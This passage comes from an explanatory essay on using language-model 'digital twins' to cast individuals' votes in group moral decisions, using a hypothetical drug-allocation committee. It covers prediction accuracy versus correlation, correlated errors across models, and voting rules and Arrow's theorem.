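Nearly all of the improvement over guessing came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. Predictions based on the full history were no more accurate than those based on the 14 demographic facts, within the margin of error.

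Its advantage is clearer in the last column. For each question, the correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other participants had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It would be 1 if the twins perfectly reproduced the differences between people and 0 if they captured none of them. The twins with full histories did best, but their correlation was only 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence.

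The paper describes five distortions in the twins. First, they are too much alike, which the paper calls insufficient individuation. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Second, the twins rely on demographic stereotypes. Third, they represent some groups better than others. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Fourth, they have ideological biases, which the same report says include too much trust in other people and in hiring by algorithm. Fifth, they are too rational and avoid mistakes that the people they model make.

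Some results from the original Twin-2K-500 tests show how large the distortions can be. In one question, a flu had a 10% chance of killing the patient and the vaccine against it had a 5% chance. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. A twin that replaces its person's view with a more respectable one no longer represents that person, even if some would consider the twin's answer better. This would harm members with unusual views the most.

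### How to score well by predicting the average person

A model can be 75% accurate about people while capturing almost nothing about how they differ. Suppose five committee members rate how wrong it would be to give a kidney to a patient who has jumped the queue, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is off by 1.2 points on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80. A model that predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 gets every difference between the members right, but each prediction is two points too high, so its accuracy is only 0.67.

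The model with the better score predicts the same opinion for all five members, while the other has a correlation of 1 but overstates how strongly everyone feels. A good individual model needs both high accuracy and high correlation, so a group can't judge a model from a study that reports only accuracy.

Even a correlation can mislead, because there are two ways to calculate it. One is to check, for a single person, whether the model gives higher answers to the questions that person rated higher. A model of the average person does well at this, since nearly everyone thinks murder is worse than littering. The other, which Peng and colleagues used, is to check, for a single question, whether the model gives higher answers for the people who rated it higher. They point out that Park and colleagues' much higher correlations were calculated the first way.

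Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both within-person and between-person correlations for a newer set of language models using the Twin-2K-500 data. The within-person correlations were medium to large. Most of the between-person correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins' answers also tended towards the middle, too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

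Personality questionnaires show a similar problem. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The researchers measured the errors separately for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait. The models were more accurate for people near the middle. At the extremes, they often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. Since most people are near the middle, a low average error can hide poor accuracy at the extremes. The models did not consistently predict better with the posts than without them.

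Wang and Siu (2026) describe this pattern in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*. They interviewed office workers about their jobs and compared the workers' opinions of new AI products with those of twins based on the interviews. The twins were "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", which means that they gave a realistic spread of opinions as a group, but each twin's opinions did not reliably match those of the worker it was based on.

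A person's moral choices are harder to predict in cases where people disagree more. In Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, over 99% of choices favoured the same patient, so one model shared by everybody would have been about 99% accurate. In the most divisive pair, the choices split 53% to 47%, so the same model would have been right about half the time. A model could therefore have high average accuracy across both kinds of pair but fail on the divisive ones, where it matters whose model votes.

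### How little of the evidence concerns ethics

Only a small part of this research concerns moral judgments. The closest test of digital twins, HugAgent, used political questions with an obvious moral side. Researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report. They then tested whether language models could infer each person's current views and predict that person's answers about situations the interview had not covered.

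The best model was 78% accurate on people's current views but only 69% accurate on their views of new situations, where people's own answers were 86% consistent two weeks later. The new situations are the better test, because an individual model has to judge cases its person has never seen. On health care, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a new situation would change someone's position, which helps to explain the drop. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The models seem to have learned which considerations change a person's position, but not how much it takes to change it.

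The table lists these results with the others. The studies define accuracy differently, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Kind of question | Study | Model's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral: who should get a kidney | Boerstler and colleagues | 89% | Models of different people agree 73% of the time |
| Moral: who should get donated food | Lee and colleagues | 83% | 78% for rules people wrote themselves |
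| Policy views in new situations | HugAgent | 69% | 86% for people's own consistency |
| Social attitudes | Park and colleagues | 83% (normalised) | 74% with demographic facts only |
| Mostly attitudes and consumer or work choices | Peng and colleagues | 75% | 73% with nothing about the person |

The moral results look the best, but they come from simple models, each trained on dozens or hundreds of one person's answers about one narrow type of choice. The kidney study had 52 participants and the food study had 14. Neither study tested its models on any other type of choice, and a model trained on Ana's kidney allocations can't predict whether she thinks a doctor may lie to a patient.

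Language-model twins can answer any question, which is much of their appeal, but most of the evidence on them doesn't concern ethics. The Twin-2K-500 tests include some moral questions, such as whether a doctor was right to operate, alongside 40 decisions about buying products. Zhang and Ma tested words associated with moral values, but they compared networks of word associations pooled across many people, so their results don't apply to individuals. Park and colleagues' 83% is not an estimate of how well a twin would represent Ana's ethics, and the true figure could be lower or higher.

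### Will richer data and stronger models close the gap?

Supporters of digital twins can reply that these are early results, and that a model with more data about Ana, or a better model, would represent her accurately. The best support for this comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann, who built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, using up to 766 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 79%, and the best correlation between people was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues had found. With one of the models, adding personal data raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in Peng and colleagues' study.

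So twins can capture real differences between people. However, Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the data. Most were about work, housing, income, migration and family, and a person's other answers on those subjects help a lot in predicting the missing ones. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. A twin that can predict whether somebody rents their home may still fail to predict whether they would allocate a scarce drug by lottery.

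The benefits of extra data also shrink. In the German study, most of the improvement came from the middle half of the data, and the last quarter added very little to the correlation. Park and colleagues say that the gains begin to level off once a model has enough evidence within a domain. HugAgent found that interviews at first raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 40% to 63%, but another model's accuracy fell from 62% to 59% as the interviews got longer.

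The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma's twins answered personality questions nearly as well, and sometimes better, when given a selection of a person's closely related answers instead of the full record. If the same holds for ethics, a few hundred of Ana's moral judgments, with her reasons, might be more useful than a complete history of her life. That would favour the approach of the food-donation project, where people judged the same kind of case the system would face. But few people will sit through hundreds of dilemmas.

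Stronger models have not predicted individuals more accurately so far. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of building twins, including a larger model and some fine-tuning, and all of them scored between 68% and 72%. Zhang and Ma's newer models scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the same tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 psychological effects found in the human sample, while the others reproduced five to seven. That is clear progress towards twins that make human mistakes as a group, but V4-Flash predicted individuals no better than the older DeepSeek models did.

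This may be because the later training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it behave less like people. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Binz and colleagues (2026) that found this effect across several families of models. If that is the reason, a more capable assistant would not necessarily imitate a person better. But the studies relied mainly on small, open or older models, and none reports results for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might do better, particularly if developers trained them to predict individuals, which is not what an assistant is for.

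Some of the gap will remain however good the models become, because people are sometimes undecided. If Ana has not made up her mind about a close case, no amount of data about her contains the answer. She might reach one by talking it over with Ben, but a prediction of where she would end up is harder to check than a prediction of what she thinks now. A good model could still predict that she is split 60–40, and the committee could then treat her vote as uncertain instead of recording a firm preference she doesn't have.

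## Do the models' errors cancel out when they are combined?

The models will get some members' judgments wrong, but the group's decision could still be right. If one model wrongly favours the lottery and another wrongly opposes it, the two mistakes cancel out, and in a large group such mistakes might balance almost exactly. But if most of the mistakes favour the same option, adding members won't make them cancel out.

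### Each prediction as a noisy copy

Kahng and colleagues give the best argument for optimism. They treat each predicted ranking as a noisy copy of that person's true ranking, using a formula that Colin Mallows published in 1957. The Mallows model measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. If a ranking is at distance *d* from the person's true ranking, the probability of predicting it is

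P = φᵈ / Z

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. When φ is close to 0, the prediction is almost always exactly right, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

Ana's true ranking is lottery, youngest, sickest. With φ at 0.25, her model predicts exactly this ranking 61% of the time and the complete reverse 1% of the time. It puts youngest above lottery, though they are next to each other in her ranking, 20% of the time, but puts sickest, her bottom option, above lottery, her top option, only 9% of the time.

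Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to voters who are all trying to perceive one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter their own true ranking, so a disagreement between Ana and Ben doesn't count as an error. They also assume that each model's errors are independent of the others'.

Under these assumptions, they prove that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart in the true profile, the probability that the predicted profile reverses them is at most εⁿ. Here *n* is the number of voters, and ε is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the required gap gets larger. If the gap is large enough for ε to be one half, the chance of a reversal is below one in a thousand with ten voters and below one in a million with twenty.

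An error changes an option's Borda points only by the number of places the option moves, and large moves are rare. To close a wide gap between two options' totals, many models would have to make large errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the product soon becomes tiny.

The gap the theorem requires depends on which pairs of options were used to measure the models' accuracy. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food-donation models at about 90%, but a choice is easier to predict when the two options are far apart in someone's ranking. Their formula implies that if the test questions typically compared options ten places apart, the same models would order neighbouring options correctly only about 58% of the time. The theorem would then require a wider gap.

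They also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When the voters' true rankings clustered around a single order and φ was 0.3 or less, the Borda count never reversed a pair. With more noise, it sometimes reversed close pairs, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap between the two options grew.

### Independent errors that don't cancel

Other reasonable rules lack this guarantee. Kahng and colleagues consider rules, such as Copeland's, that must return the order given by head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent order. They prove that for any amount of noise, some profiles with large majorities will probably produce a wrong predicted order, and that adding voters makes this more likely.

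Their proof uses a profile that fits the drug committee. Suppose 55 members share Ana's ranking (lottery, youngest, sickest) and 45 share Ben's (youngest, sickest, lottery). With φ at 0.25, the results are:

| | True profile | Predicted profile, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for lottery over youngest | 55 | 48 |
| Borda points for youngest | 145 | 132 |
| Borda points for lottery | 110 | 107 |
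| Borda points for sickest | 45 | 61 |

The lottery wins every head-to-head contest in the true profile but loses to youngest first in the predicted profile. Ana's group ranks these two options next to each other, so the models often reverse them, and the lottery loses 11 votes. Ben's group ranks them two places apart, so the models reverse them less often, and the lottery gains only about 4 votes. The models' errors are independent, but they still favour youngest first because Ana's group ranks the two options closer together than Ben's group does.

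The Borda count gives the same order in both columns. However, it puts youngest first even in the true profile, where 55 of the 100 members prefer the lottery. Its stability is a good reason to use it, but only if the members would also accept its result for their real rankings.

The Borda count's advantage in stability can also be small. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectured that it is the most stable ranked rule among those that never elect a candidate who would lose every head-to-head contest. The conjecture assumes, among other things, that voters' rankings are random. In Heilman's estimates for three candidates, giving each ballot a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one changed the winner 6.6% of the time under the Borda count and 11.7% under Copeland's rule. With a 10% chance of replacement, the figures were 21.4% and 24.3%.

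### How 88% accuracy can always give the wrong verdict

A yes-or-no vote avoids the complications of ranking. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members would vote yes, and each model predicts its member's vote correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. On average, the models predict 57 yes votes, 51 from members who would vote yes and 6 from members who would vote no. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the models predict a yes majority about 97% of the time. With 1,000 members in the same proportions, they are practically certain to predict one.

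Now suppose the models share a bias that turns 12 of the yes votes into no and never does the reverse. The models are right about 88 of the 100 members, which is better than before, but the predicted vote is 48 to 52, so the verdict is wrong every time. With 1,000 members and the same error rate, the predicted vote would be 480 to 520, and the verdict would still be wrong.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the result depends on the difference between the errors in each direction. Yes loses 9 votes and gains 6 when the errors are independent, a net loss of 3, but it loses 12 and gains none when the models share a lean. Yes had 10 votes more than half, so it keeps its majority in the first case and loses it in the second. A group should therefore worry most about close votes, even if its models are quite accurate.

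### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

The food-donation system fits the independence assumption fairly well, because each participant's model learned only from that participant's answers. But all the models were weighted sums, so the models of participants who preferred medium-sized organisations would tend to make the same kind of mistake.

Digital twins have much more in common, because the same language model is usually used to simulate every member. Juries have a similar problem. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury's majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors' votes have a common cause, because the jurors have all seen the same evidence. If that evidence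 is misleading, it can mislead them all. A shared language model can likewise cause errors across a whole group of digital twins.

Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

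Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related. On one set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

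Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived the error that remains in an infinitely large committee. If each model is right with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between the underlying scores that produce their votes, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*)

where Φ is the same function as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The researchers collected 174,384 votes from 28 models and found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. If every model is 80% accurate, the formula gives an error of about 14% for an infinite committee, compared with 20% for one model. Repeated answers from the same model usually had a correlation close to 1, so asking it again added almost nothing.

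People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These studies are indirect evidence about virtual democracy because their models all answer questions that have one right answer, while Ana's and Ben's models should give different answers when Ana and Ben disagree. Still, digital twins sometimes share a bias, as the Twin-2K-500 twins did towards accepting the flu vaccine. Researchers have to compare predicted votes with real ones to find out how much such biases matter to a group.

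### Recovering the priorities of 267 Brazilians

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) made this comparison in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from the same Brazilian volunteers as Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes.

The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as age, education and political views. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their details alone. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right about 77% of the time, and several others about 70%. Two people with the same details would have received the same predictions, so these were not fully individual models.

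To measure what the group wanted, the researchers calculated each policy's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it won. This works much like a Borda count but doesn't need complete rankings. They used R² to measure how closely the win rates from a small sample of participants matched those of all 267. R² is 100% when one set of win rates perfectly predicts the other.

A random sample of 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on those people and added its predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, R² rose to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. So predicted votes can recover much of a group's ranking when few real votes are available, even though many individual predictions are wrong.

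However, the models shared some errors. Without fine-tuning, the language models always chose whichever policy came first, regardless of whose vote they were predicting. After fine-tuning, all six predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, and college graduates more accurately than other people. A majority vote among the six models did no better than the single models, which would be surprising if their errors were independent. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind.

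### Later tests in elections and city budgets

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had language models vote in place of real people in US presidential elections and in a vote on how the Swiss city of Aarau should spend part of its budget. In the US elections, the models matched people's individual choices 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters spread points over many projects, individual consistency was only about 6%. But the models' votes and the real votes produced much more similar sets of winning projects, with an average consistency of about 70% under rules designed to represent voters proportionally.

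Some of the agreement in Aarau comes from the voting rule rather than from cancelling errors. One of the proportional rules, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can afford them. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they often win no matter who votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that 84% of the winning projects still won when 80% of the voters stayed away. When a rule gives similar results for very different ballots, many of the models' mistakes won't change the outcome.

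National elections provide good evidence too. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech voters, and some of its models predicted the parties' vote shares about as accurately as late opinion polls.

Two of the researchers behind the Aarau study then looked at which voters the models got wrong. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of 10,912 Americans who had voted in three presidential elections. The table compares the predicted and real vote shares, first for everyone and then for the racial, gender or education group with the largest error.

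| Model and election | Individual accuracy | Error in overall vote share | Largest group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 82% | 2.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Claude, 2016 | 83% | 0.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Claude, 2020 | 85% | 3.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Llama, 2012 | 79% | 8.3 points | 12.7 points |
| Llama, 2016 | 82% | 4.7 points | 17.1 points |
| Llama, 2020 | 85% | 1.4 points | 16.9 points |

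For the 2016 election, Claude got about one voter in six wrong, but its overall vote share was almost exactly right. Llama's errors for the 2012 election were much closer to the shared lean in the worked example. They moved 8.3% of the total vote towards the Republican, enough to turn a Democratic win with up to 58% of the vote into a loss.

Claude's good overall result depended on who was in the group. It predicted too few Democratic votes from men and too many from women, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. These errors partly offset each other in a mixed electorate, but they wouldn't in a group of men. In 2020, Claude's error for men was 10.6 points, so it would probably have predicted that a group of men who favoured the Democrat by 55 to 45 favoured the Republican.

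### Can the group correct a shared lean?

Qi and colleagues had each model predict every vote five times and took the majority answer. Claude gave the same answer all five times for over 99% of voters, so this made almost no difference. Telling the model not to under-represent the views of a voter's racial or ethnic community sometimes made its predictions worse. In 2020, it raised Claude's error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although that group had only 89 people.

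Changing the information the model received about each voter worked better in some cases. Leaving out gender reduced Claude's largest error for either gender in 2020 from 10.7 to 6.2 points. Leaving out education reduced its largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But when the researchers left out race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes significantly reduced individual accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

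A group could also measure the lean by asking a random sample of members to vote on some cases and comparing their votes with the predictions, then correct later results by that amount. This would work if the lean stayed the same from case to case, but Llama's lean shrank from 8.3 points in 2012 to 1.4 points in 2020. Correcting the 2020 result by the 2012 lean would have made it less accurate.

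## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a faithful combination?

Even if every individual model is perfect, so there are no errors to cancel out, the committee can still fail to reach a decision. Adding one member is enough to show how.

Cho joins Ana and Ben. Cho wants to treat the sickest patient first, thinks a lottery would be second best, and likes treating the youngest first least of all. The profile is now:

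| | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Lottery | Youngest | Sickest |
| Second choice | Youngest | Sickest | Lottery |
| Third choice | Sickest | Lottery | Youngest |

Ana and Cho prefer the lottery to treating the youngest first. Ana and Ben prefer treating the youngest first to treating the sickest first. But Ben and Cho prefer treating the sickest first to the lottery. Whichever policy the committee picks, two of its three members prefer one of the others. This pattern, in which the majority's preferences form a loop even though each member's ranking is consistent, is called a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785.

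The Borda count produces a tie. Each policy has one first place, one second and one third, so each gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points.

The committee could vote in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second. But the policy that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If round one is between the lottery and youngest first, the lottery wins and then loses to sickest first. If the committee holds the lottery back until round two, the lottery wins.

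More accurate predictions would not break the cycle, but a prediction error might. If Cho's model wrongly ranked the lottery above sickest first, the lottery would beat both other options, and the system would report a clear decision that the real committee had never reached.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet and Borda studied particular voting rules. Kenneth Arrow started from the other end, by listing properties that a good rule should have and asking which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the list in its modern form, with five conditions:

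- The rule works for any profile, whatever combination of rankings the members turn out to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- It respects unanimity. If every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
- It has no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each member ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.

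Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the consistency condition, because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count fails only independence. Letting Ana decide everything would meet every condition except the one against dictators.

The drug committee faces a similar problem even though it needs only a winner, not a full ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a theorem like Arrow's covers rules that pick only a winner. Accurate models of the members don't help either, because Arrow's theorem applies even to the members' true rankings.

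However, a rule that breaks down on some profiles may work well on most. If three people rank three policies at random, without ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles, and only 12 of them, or one in 18, produce a majority cycle. Cycles may be more or less common in real groups, depending on how their members disagree. But any rule that meets the other four conditions will fail on some profile, and *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) gives a simple procedure for finding one on which the rule's ranking contradicts itself.

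### Why the conditions conflict

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a compact proof of the theorem using decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the rule does too, however everyone else ranks them. The whole committee is decisive because the rule respects unanimity. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leads to a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

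The profile in the table shows how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose Ana and Ben together are decisive. They both rank youngest first above sickest first, so the rule must too. If the rule ranks the lottery above sickest first, Ana has prevailed against both Ben and Cho. If it doesn't, then it ranks youngest first above sickest first, and sickest first at least level with the lottery. Consistency then requires it to rank youngest first above the lottery, so Ben has prevailed against both Ana and Cho. Either way, one person has overruled everyone else about one pair of options.

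That power over one pair extends to every other pair. Suppose Ana prevailed in ranking the lottery above sickest first. By independence, she will prevail on that pair whenever the others oppose her, wherever anyone places youngest first. Now take a new profile in which Ana ranks the lottery above sickest first, and sickest first above youngest first. Ben and Cho both prefer sickest first to the other two options, which they may rank in either order.

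The rule must put the lottery above sickest first, because Ana prevails on that pair, and sickest first above youngest first, because everyone ranks them that way. By consistency, it must also put the lottery above youngest first. But Ben and Cho were free to rank the lottery and youngest first either way, and by independence only the members' rankings of those two affect how the rule compares them. So the rule puts the lottery above youngest first whenever Ana does. Repeating the argument shows that her ranking decides every pair.

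The same two steps work for any finite number of members. Since the first step uses the rankings from a majority cycle, the cycle is a problem for every rule that meets the conditions, not only for majority voting.

### When members disagree along one line

A group doesn't need a rule that can handle every profile if some profiles will never occur. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such preferences, which he called single-peaked, and an odd number of members, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the median member's favourite at the top.

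For example, the committee might agree to hold a lottery and argue only about how many extra tickets to give younger patients. Ana wants none, Cho wants a few and Ben wants many. A few extra tickets beats each of the other options by two votes to one.

The original three policies cannot be arranged on a line so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. That would require a middle policy that nobody ranks last, but each of the three is somebody's last choice.

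Many ethical disagreements will have this problem, because people disagree about several things at once. The food-donation models used eight factors, and the self-driving car models used 23. When options vary in two or more independent ways, usually no option beats all the others by majority vote, and a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to any other.

Discussion among the group's members might have prevented the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. People may still disagree about the best option, but they come to agree on what the disagreement is about. Virtual democracy leaves out this step because it combines the models' votes without any discussion.

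### Letting other options affect the result

The Borda count can handle any profile because it gives up independence. This explains the example from Noothigattu and colleagues in which the winner changes from *x* to *y* when *u* and *v* become unavailable. Half the voters hold each of the two rankings in the table. Counting each half as one voter, the points are:

| | From *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* | From *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v* | Total | Total with only *w*, *x* and *y* |
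|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| *y* | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| *u* | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| *w* | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *v* | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |

Both halves rank *x* above *u* and *v*, so *x* gets four of its six points from those two options, while *y* gets only two of its points from them. Copeland's rule also switches from *x* to *y*.

Strictly speaking, independence concerns changes in people's rankings, not the removal of options. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after an election, and some critics think he confused the two. But the Borda count fails both versions of the condition. If all five options stayed available and both halves moved *u* and *v* to the bottom, *y* would win by 7 points to 6, even though nobody had changed how they ranked *x* against *y*.

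Whether this is a fault is debatable. Gerry Mackie objects that independence excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would forbid a rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare George W. Bush with Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. Likewise, a voter who ranks two options between *x* and *y* may well see a bigger difference between *x* and *y* than a voter who ranks *x* and *y* next to each other.

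But the voter may see no such difference, because the number of options in between depends on who wrote the list. Suppose the hospital splits the lottery into two policies, one where a computer draws the winner and one where a nurse draws a name from a box. All three members slightly prefer the computer and otherwise keep their rankings. The Borda count had been tied, but listing the lottery twice makes the computer version win with 6 points, against 5 for sickest first, 4 for youngest first and 3 for the box.

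Halpern and colleagues describe the same weakness in reward models, which rank answers much as a Borda count does. A language model can word one answer in many ways, and the number of versions that people compare depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered them. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. The food-donation system had a milder version of the problem, because opening or closing one pantry could in principle change which of two others ranked higher.

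Accepting a less consistent ranking in order to keep independence gains a group little. Suppose the rule must be consistent when it ranks one option strictly above another, but not when it declares ties. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules left are oligarchies, in which a set of members gets its way when they all agree and each of them can veto the rest. If all three members of the drug committee had a veto, the rule would declare every pair of policies tied, because the members don't all agree on any pair.

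### Drawing lots

The committee could also draw one member's name at random and follow that person's ranking. No member is a dictator before the draw, and the resulting ranking is always consistent and respects unanimous preferences. The method satisfies a form of independence, because the chance that one option ranks above another depends only on how many members prefer it to the other.

Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on rules that produce probabilities instead of a single answer. They think such rules could suit language models, whose responses already vary. Always giving the same answer to a controversial question might be unfair, since any one answer will leave out some considerations on one side. Freedman's second kidney-exchange algorithm also relied on chance.

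But choosing at random makes a system treat similar cases differently. Two patients in the same condition might come to the hospital a week apart, and only one might get the drug because of a draw that had nothing to do with either of them. The draw will also sometimes pick a member whose view nearly everyone else rejects.

Even Ana, who likes lotteries, has no special reason to like drawing a member's name. She wants every patient to have an equal chance of getting the drug, but the draw gives every policy an equal chance instead. Two times out of three, the drug would go straight to the youngest or the sickest patient.

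### Asking how strongly people feel

A ranking doesn't show whether Ben thinks a lottery would be slightly worse than his other options or an outrage. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's to another's. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to avoid the theorem. The rule also has to compare strengths between people.

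Grading is a more modest way to get extra information. Each member grades every option in words, and the option with the highest median grade wins. With an odd number of members, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered this possibility.

The members do have to mean the same thing by the grades. Suppose the committee uses a scale of excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and Cho might be either a strict grader or a generous one:

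| | Ana | Ben | Cho, if strict | Cho, if generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Excellent | Terrible | Poor | Good |
| Youngest first | Acceptable | Good | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Sickest first | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent |

Youngest first wins with a median grade of acceptable if Cho grades strictly, but the lottery wins with a median of good if Cho grades generously. Cho ranks the policies in the same order both times, so the result may depend on how strictly Cho grades rather than on anyone's moral views. If members' standards can differ a great deal, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies to them.

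### Why averaging the models is not an escape

The voting rules' agreement in the self-driving car system might seem to avoid the whole problem, but it comes only after averaging has settled the conflict. Suppose the committee's models score the policies like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Youngest first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sickest first | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

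These scores produce the same majority cycle as before, but their average puts the lottery clearly ahead. If the system uses the Thurstone-Mosteller formula to generate rankings from the averaged model, about 75% of them will put the lottery above sickest first, although two of the three members rank the two the other way. The generated rankings contain no majority cycle, so the voting rules all give the same result.

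Multiplying Ben's scores by three leaves his ranking unchanged. But "youngest first" then takes the lead with an average of 1.33, and all the voting rules select it instead.

### A limit on alignment, or a choice to defend?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to the people whose comparisons train a language model through RLHF, and concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. In one example, 30% of these people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. The result is a majority cycle: 55% prefer output 1 to output 2, 75% prefer output 2 to output 3, and 70% prefer output 3 to output 1.

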